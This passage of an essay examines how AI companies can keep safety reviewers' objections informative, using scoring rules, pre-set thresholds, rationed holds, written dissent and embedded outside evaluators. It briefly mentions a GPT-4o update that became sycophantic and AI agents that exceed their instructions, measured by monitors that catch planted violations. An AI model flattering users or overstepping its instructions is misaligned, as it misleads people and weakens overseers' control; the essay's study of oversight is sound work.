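A company could learn much more from safety objections by keeping a short record of every review, including those that end in clearance. A team that objects 20 times in 25 reviews is very different from one that objects 20 times in 200. The record should include the reviewers' verdict, how strong they thought their evidence was, who received the verdict and when, and what managers decided and why. Reviewers should rate their evidence before they hear the decision, because afterward they may remember every rejected objection as a strong one.

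Totals alone can mislead, as they do for doctors who override drug warnings. Suppose managers heed 10 of one team's 14 objections to launches and 15 of another team's 65. The success rate is 71 percent for the first team and 23 percent for the second, which looks like a clear case of dilution.

| | Objections heeded | Strong objections heeded | Weak objections heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that objects to 14 launches | 10 of 14 | 10 of 12 | 0 of 2 |
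| Team that objects to 65, if managers read the evidence | 15 of 65 | 15 of 18 | 0 of 47 |
| Team that objects to 65, if managers can't tell its objections apart | 15 of 65 | 4 of 18 | 11 of 47 |

In the second row, managers heed strong objections exactly as often as they do for the first team, so adding 47 weak objections has not hurt the busy team, except perhaps by losing it some goodwill. In the third row, managers heed about the same share of strong and weak objections, which means the weak ones have kept managers from picking out the strong ones.

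A real company reviews too few major models for such a clear comparison. Suppose managers heed three of four strong objections from a quiet team and one of four from a busy one. If the team made no difference and managers heeded four of the eight objections, a gap at least this large in the quiet team's favour would arise by chance 24 percent of the time. Recording each finding separately would help, since one review can produce dozens. But findings about the same model aren't independent, so 60 findings from one launch provide less evidence than 60 from different launches.

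A company could test dilution more directly by showing managers old findings of known quality from launches they hadn't worked on. Some managers would see a finding under the name of a team that often objects, and others would see it under the name of a team that seldom does. If the finding persuades fewer managers under the first name, that team's reputation is reducing its influence. The experiment wouldn't require delaying or releasing a real model, but managers may be more open-minded in an exercise than when their own product is at stake.

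OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra decisions give no counts of objections, clearances or overrulings. Its safety reports describe many test results and some unresolved worries, so readers can learn what the company knew about a model, but the reports are much less useful for working out how often staff wanted a different decision. Companies may already have some of the information needed to work that out, such as the internal criticism of Anthropic's risk reports.

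Without such a record, the public knows mainly about unusual cases. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o decision because the update went visibly wrong, and it confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra after a newspaper had reported it. Nobody has much reason to write about a manager who correctly overrules a weak objection, or a reviewer who quietly persuades engineers to fix a problem. Published cases can therefore show that objections sometimes fail and sometimes succeed, but they are a poor guide to how often either happens. They may be an even poorer guide to other companies, since all the cases here come from OpenAI.

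### When objecting might cost someone their job

A count of objections can also mislead if reviewers are afraid. Staff who think an objection might end their careers will raise only the concerns they feel surest about. They may stay silent even when they expect managers to believe them, unlike the advisers in Morris's model, who hide a true warning so that people will believe the next one.

The selective team from the 100-launch example objects 14 times and is right 4 times. If fear made it keep quiet unless the evidence was overwhelming, it might object to only 2 dangerous launches and 1 safe one.

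| | Danger after an objection | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviewers became afraid | 29% | 1.2% |
| After | 67% | 3.1% |

An objection is now more than twice as alarming as before, and a launch without one is about two and a half times as dangerous. A manager who knows this should take the few remaining objections very seriously and stop treating silence as approval. If holding a launch does 3 units of harm and a disaster does 100, the 3.1 percent chance of danger when nobody objects is just enough to justify a hold. The company should then hold even those launches, so fear has made the team's clearances useless.

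Managers who don't know that their staff are afraid to object will probably conclude that the team's judgement has improved, because it raises fewer objections and a higher share of them are justified. One way to check is to compare objections with test results. If models fail as many tests as before but reviewers object to fewer launches, the models haven't become safer, and either the reviewers' standards or their willingness to speak must have changed.

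Fear and dilution can also make each other worse. A reviewer has less reason to take a personal risk if managers are unlikely to listen. Suppose a reviewer cares 20 times as much about preventing a disaster as about keeping the job, and an objection carries a 10 percent risk of dismissal. If managers heed half of all objections, speaking up is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. If they heed only one in ten, the threshold rises to 5 percent, so the reviewer will let some real dangers pass even though the risk of dismissal hasn't changed.

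All this assumes that fear makes people more selective about evidence, but it might instead change which people speak. Those with savings or another job offer can object more freely than someone whose visa depends on the job. If the least frightened people are also good judges of danger, their objections remain useful. But a team might have eight careful reviewers and two who object to every launch, whatever the risk to themselves. If fear silences the careful eight, every launch will still get two objections, and managers will learn nothing from them. A manager should therefore check whether an objector has ever cleared a launch before giving the objection extra weight because it took courage.

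A company can create this fear without punishing anyone for objecting. If it dismisses a safety reviewer for some other reason, such as mishandling confidential information, it may be unable to publish the evidence. Colleagues who can't check the stated reason will reasonably give some weight to the possibility that the reviewer was dismissed for objecting, particularly if the reviewer had recently argued against a launch. The remaining reviewers may then say less, even if the company acted fairly.

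Resignation is the only form of objection that the threat of dismissal can't deter. It is usually convincing evidence that someone is sincere, because people seldom give up a well-paid job to make a point they don't believe. It is weaker evidence that they are right, and if they leave over a long series of disagreements, it can be hard to tell which launch or decision they object to. They can also resign only once, and the company then has one fewer employee willing to object.

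## Ways to keep objections informative

A company whose managers have stopped listening to its safety team can change the rules for raising and answering objections. Banks, nuclear regulators, carmakers and software firms have all had to stop people from ignoring routine warnings. Their solutions deal with different causes, such as exaggeration, disagreement about acceptable risk, and managers who don't read what reviewers send them.

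### Putting a number on every launch

Managers learn little from the label "serious" if reviewers can attach it to anything without consequence. A company can instead ask reviewers to estimate the probability that a launch will lead to a particular harm, of a stated severity, by a stated date. Reviewers do this for every launch, including those they clear. For example, a reviewer might estimate a 4 percent chance that, within six months, criminals will use the model in an attack that does more than $10 million of damage. The company later compares these estimates with what happened.

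Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the usual way to score them in 1950. If a reviewer gives a probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

score = (*p* − *o*)²

The company averages the scores, and lower is better. Suppose a reviewer believes the chance of harm is 10 percent. Reporting 10 percent gives an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. Reporting 50 percent gives 0.25, and reporting zero gives 0.10. In general, a reviewer who believes *q* but reports *p* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The reviewer can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so reviewers get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

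The next table applies the rule to the 100 launches from the earlier example, 5 of them dangerous.

| What the team reports | Average score |
|---|---|
| 29% for 14 launches and 1.2% for the rest (the selective team) | 0.038 |
| 5% for every launch | 0.048 |
| 50% for every launch | 0.25 |
| 90% for every launch | 0.77 |

A team that always sounds the alarm scores very badly, but one that just repeats the base rate scores quite well, at 0.048, without telling managers anything new. Managers should therefore compare each team's score with 0.048, not zero.

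Scoring does little to deter a reviewer who badly wants to stop one particular launch. If managers hold any launch with a forecast risk above 10 percent, a reviewer who believes the risk is 2 percent can get a hold by reporting 12. The exaggeration adds an expected penalty of only (0.12 − 0.02)², or 0.01, on one forecast among many. Scores are better at detecting repeated exaggeration. A reviewer who reports 12 percent for 50 launches with a true risk of 2 percent is forecasting six disasters, when there will probably be about one. If 12 percent were right, the chance of seeing one or none would be only about 1 percent.

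Few AI companies have 50 comparable launches against which to check a reviewer's forecasts, and nobody learns what a stopped launch would have done. Reviewers can get around both problems by also forecasting results they will soon learn, such as whether an outside tester will break a certain safeguard within 40 hours. They can make dozens of these forecasts about one model, and they will learn the results whether or not the company releases it. Skill at predicting test results may not carry over to predicting disasters, but if a reviewer is badly wrong about the tests, their other forecasts probably deserve some doubt.

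Weather forecasters show that people can learn to give accurate probabilities. Murphy and Winkler reported in 1977 that when American forecasters gave a certain chance of rain, it rained about that often. Forecasters, though, find out the next day whether it rained, and they get this feedback thousands of times in a career. There is more direct evidence that probabilities help the person receiving the advice. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game, adding a probability to the advice helped more than making the advice less cautious.

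### Thresholds fixed before the test

People who argue about a test result after seeing it are tempted to change the pass mark. If the company sets the pass mark beforehand, a failed test leads to a hold on the release without anyone having to trust the safety team's judgement. The company can also limit the number of attempts, which stops managers from retesting only the models that fail. Setting both in advance counters the team's known leaning towards caution and the managers' leaning towards release.

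Current AI safety frameworks are built around such thresholds but allow exceptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets leaders overrule the advisory group. It also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then confirm that the overall risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic needs its board's approval to rely heavily on a similar argument. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to justify any material change within 30 days.

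Outsiders can therefore usually see when a company moves a threshold, but it is harder for them to check a company's claim that a model falls just short of one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August 2026. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version, which the outside evaluator METR read, Anthropic gave a best estimate only slightly under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

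METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A threshold can't settle an argument if the measurement is too rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate, based on benchmark scores, that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so an honest optimist and an honest pessimist could put the same models on opposite sides of a threshold of 2. The rule should also state what happens when the result is unclear. OpenAI has sometimes treated the threshold as crossed in such cases, which is cautious but produces more false alarms.

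Thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so no threshold could have caught the problem. A company that relies on thresholds still needs reviewers who can object to unfamiliar dangers. It may take their objections more seriously if tests have replaced most of the routine ones.

### A limited number of holds

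A company could give its safety team the power to stop launches, but only a fixed number of times a year. The theory comes from Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), which considers people who face many separate decisions of the same kind and have a reason to exaggerate in each. If everyone knows how often strong objections should be justified on average, the organisation can require each person's reports to match that frequency.

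Suppose managers know that about 14 launches in 100 deserve a hold but can't tell which, and they let the team hold exactly 14. A team that uses a hold on a fairly safe launch will have one fewer for a dangerous one. The team may want more caution everywhere than its managers do, but it will often rank the launches in the same order. The limit keeps the team from exaggerating but preserves its ranking, which is what managers most need. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the loss from exaggeration shrinks towards zero as the number of linked decisions grows.

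There is some experimental support for limiting strong objections. Engelmann and Grimm (2012) had people vote on issues and say how strongly they felt. People usually claimed strong feelings when they could do so every time, but they were far more honest when these claims were limited.

The theorem requires many decisions because the right number of holds varies by chance. If each launch independently has a 14 percent chance of deserving a hold, 100 launches will need 14 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Ten launches will need 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1, which is nearly as large as the ration. A company with ten major launches a year would often give its team too many holds or too few. The team also sees launches one at a time, so it may run out of holds in the spring, or save them for a danger that never comes and use up the rest in December.

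The limit on holds does the most harm when dangerous launches become more common. Suppose they rise from 5 to 20 in 100. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as before, the selective team would want to hold 24 launches, of which 16 are dangerous and 8 are safe. With only 14 holds, it has to let 10 of those launches proceed. If it can tell which of its suspicions are strongest, it may stop 14 dangerous launches and miss 6. If it can't, it will stop about 9 and miss 11. Without the limit, it would have missed 4.

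Professional tennis has used a more forgiving limit. Players could challenge a line judge's call, and they lost a challenge only if they were wrong. Under this rule, only false alarms would count against a safety team's allowance. In the example, the number of false alarms falls from 10 to 8 when danger becomes more common, so the limit doesn't constrain the team. But a camera could settle a line call within seconds, while a company often never finds out whether an objection was right, so this kind of ration makes sense only for objections that a further test can confirm or refute.

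Asking a safety team to rank problems, without limiting how many holds it can place, may capture some of the benefit. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed in 2007 that an adviser with the same bias on several issues can often rank them credibly, even when nobody would believe a statement about any one of them. Managers could ask a team with 60 complaints about a model to rank them. Ranking one complaint as worse means ranking another as less bad, so managers would know which to read first.

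### Agreed tolerances

Google's software engineers faced a similar conflict over reliability. Developers wanted to release new features, while the staff responsible for keeping services running knew that most outages follow a change and so had a reason to resist every release. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google's engineers, describes the company's solution, the *error budget*. Both sides first agree on how much failure is acceptable. If a service receives 10 million requests a month and should answer 99.9 percent of them, 10,000 may fail. As long as failures stay below that number, the developers may release what they like. In a sample policy Google published, once the budget is used up, all releases except urgent fixes stop until the service is back within its target.

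Under this arrangement nobody has to object, and nobody's bias matters once the two sides have agreed on the number. Developers also have a reason to test their own work, because an outage may block a later release. The evidence that it works is weak, since it comes mostly from Google and other companies that adopted it and liked it.

An AI company could set similar tolerances for frequent, recoverable faults. It might allow its agents to exceed their instructions in 5 of every 100,000 tasks, which is a budget of 50 per million. An agent that did so 20 times in a million tasks would be well within the budget, but if it did so 80 times, the next update would have to wait.

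Developers under such a rule gain from not noticing violations. The company can check for this by planting violations and counting how many its monitors catch. If they catch only 40 percent, the 20 recorded violations imply about 50 real ones, and the agent has no budget left. A tolerance doesn't work for catastrophic harms, such as a model assisting with a biological attack, because even one is unacceptable. Reviewers still have to judge those dangers before anything has gone wrong.

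### Objections that require a written answer

Some government bodies require a written reply to objections, because better labels won't help if managers have stopped reading the objections. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactor safety, an employee who disagrees with a decision can file a *differing professional opinion*. A panel, with one member chosen from names the employee suggests, studies the issue and writes a report. A senior manager then makes a decision and has to explain it in writing, and the employee can appeal.

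The results are mixed. Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the commission, raised concerns in the early 1990s about cracked tubes in reactors' steam generators. An expert committee agreed with some of them in 2001. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed they could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The commission's managers rejected his opinion and then his appeal in 2014, but he got a detailed technical answer, which few overruled reviewers at a private company can expect.

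The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971, lets diplomats send disagreements about policy directly to the department's senior leaders. The policy planning staff should acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a full reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals. Diplomats have usually sent only a handful of messages a year, so the channel hasn't been overused.

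Several well-known dissent messages had little visible effect, despite having many signatures. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. In 2017, about 1,000 signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries, and his press secretary said that they could accept the policy or leave. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. It fell about a month later, before the withdrawal was complete. These cases make dissent look less effective than it is, because messages usually leak when they concern a president's most prominent policies, which are the hardest to change. A message about a visa rule that stayed private might have much more effect.

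A required reply ensures that someone reads the objection and gives a reason that others can check later. Writing a careful dissent also takes effort, which discourages trivial ones, as Takáts's reporting fee would. But managers can treat the reply as a formality, and 60 working days is too slow for a company that plans to launch in two weeks. An AI company would have to promise an answer within a few days and delay the launch until it arrives. With 65 objections a year, the replies might soon become form letters, so this channel works best for the few disagreements that reviewers and managers can't resolve in conversation.

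### The cord on the assembly line

Toyota's factories are the main counterexample to the advice to object rarely. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord above the line, which turns on a light and plays a tune. A team leader comes over at once, and the line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the work area. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, found that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

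Roughly 1 pull in 12 was therefore serious enough for a stop, which is close to the share of the broad team's objections that concern a dangerous launch. Team leaders kept coming anyway. A worker who pulls the cord is only asking someone to take a look, so the worker doesn't seem wrong if the problem is minor. The visit takes a minute, and the worker and team leader soon know whether there was a problem. They also fix the cause if they can, so the same worker has less reason to pull the cord the next day.

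A quick check changes the calculation for the 100 launches. Suppose holding a launch costs 10 units, a disaster costs 100, and a check that reliably shows whether a launch is dangerous costs half a unit. The company checks each launch its team objects to, and holds it only if the check finds a danger.

| Which launches the company checks | Cost of checks | Cost of holds | Cost of disasters | Total |
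|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the selective team objects to | 7 | 40 | 100 | 147 |
| Those the broad team objects to | 32.5 | 50 | 0 | 82.5 |
| All of them | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

A rational manager ignored the broad team when there was no check, and lost 500 units. Adding the check makes the broad team the best of the three, and it stays ahead of the selective team as long as the loss from a check is less than about 1.8 units, or roughly a sixth of the loss from a hold.

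This approach suits some decisions at AI companies. An engineer can pause a training run for an hour while a colleague looks at a strange result, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts is similar. A worry about how millions of people will use a model over the next year is harder to handle this way, because nobody can resolve it in a minute, or perhaps at all before the launch. A company that copies the cord also has to send someone every time a worker pulls it, because workers will soon stop pulling it if the team leader stops coming, or comes and complains.

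### A second reader outside the company

Italy's financial intelligence unit could tell that banks were overrating their own reports because it also rated the reports itself. An outside assessor can check a safety team's objections in the same way. Suppose the broad team objects to a launch, which puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 7.7 percent. An assessor as accurate as the selective team then examines the model. If the assessor also objects, the chance rises to 39 percent, and if the assessor clears the model, it falls to 1.8 percent. Managers would have good reason to act on the two objections together, even if they had good reason to ignore the broad team's objection alone.

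This calculation assumes that the assessor and the team make their mistakes independently. An assessor who sees only the tests the company chose to run may miss whatever the company missed, which would make agreement between the assessor and the team much weaker evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI both became more open in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR staff moved into the company and can publish without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require them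 to remove certain sensitive findings.

Those removals can be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to rely on METR's reputation, just as managers have to rely on a reviewer's when the reviewer gives a verdict without evidence. METR was at least allowed to say what kind of evidence was missing and whether it mattered. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an exercise with four companies, needed fewer omissions. It says that, with exceptions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was redacted.

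The Anthropic assessment was also small for such a big company. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

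METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work, but the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic also invited in, is paid. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An assessor who depends on the company for income, or just for permission to come back, may mention only the clearest dangers, like a reviewer who fears dismissal.

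OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. The agreements of November 2026 are looser. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and may explain publicly what limited its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

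Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, unpaid project that covers OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several researchers felt let down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees.

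Those conversations matter for independence because an employee can tell an assessor which tests nobody ran or which objection a manager dismissed, and test results show neither. METR is more likely to find something new at OpenAI than an assessor who only checks the company's tests, because METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

The White House accord of September 2026 would extend some of these arrangements to six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The committee hears from the internal team and the auditor, so it can compare their reports and notice when managers have dismissed a warning that both gave.

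The accord is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines that the companies have since accepted. They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and aim to hold a first committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The auditors are also asked to judge whether the controls work, not to advise on particular launches, so a company could pass its audit and still ignore a sound objection.

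### Which rules work together

The main weakness of rationing holds is that the ration may be too small, which managers can correct using the team's probability forecasts. If the forecasts for the year add up to 5 dangerous launches, 14 holds may be enough. If they add up to 20, managers should raise the ration. The team could inflate its forecasts to win more holds, so an outside assessor should compare them with the test results before managers raise it.

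Probability forecasts work less well when crossing a threshold automatically triggers a hold. A reviewer who knows the threshold is 10 percent has a strong reason to report 12 percent instead of 8. Companies can base automatic holds on test results and treat the forecasts as advice. Or they can have several reviewers make forecasts without seeing each other's and use the average, which limits how much any one person can change the result.

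Rationing holds conflicts with a Toyota-style cord if the company counts every pause as a hold. Workers who had only 14 pulls a year would save them for emergencies and let through the small faults that Toyota catches early. The ration should therefore cover only full holds and leave quick checks unlimited. A team that needs a fifteenth hold can then ask for it in a written dissent, since a team with a good case will be willing to write it down and a senior manager will have to answer it.

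Companies need to keep formal dissent separate from scoring. An engineer may file only one dissent in a career, and a single outcome is almost no evidence of whether it was reasonable. Scoring it would also give the engineer another reason to stay silent. Objections made through an anonymous channel can't count toward anyone's score, but that is an acceptable loss if the channel lets a company hear from people who are afraid.

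Reviewers could become less honest in internal records if outsiders can read them. A reviewer who thinks a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening may write 15 percent because an auditor, a journalist or a court might read the forecast afterward. Banks report innocent customers for the same reason, to avoid blame for missing a guilty one. Other reviewers will stop writing their doubts down and raise them only in conversation. The company can reduce this fear by judging reviewers on their scores over many forecasts, never on a single missed danger, while still letting assessors see every forecast.
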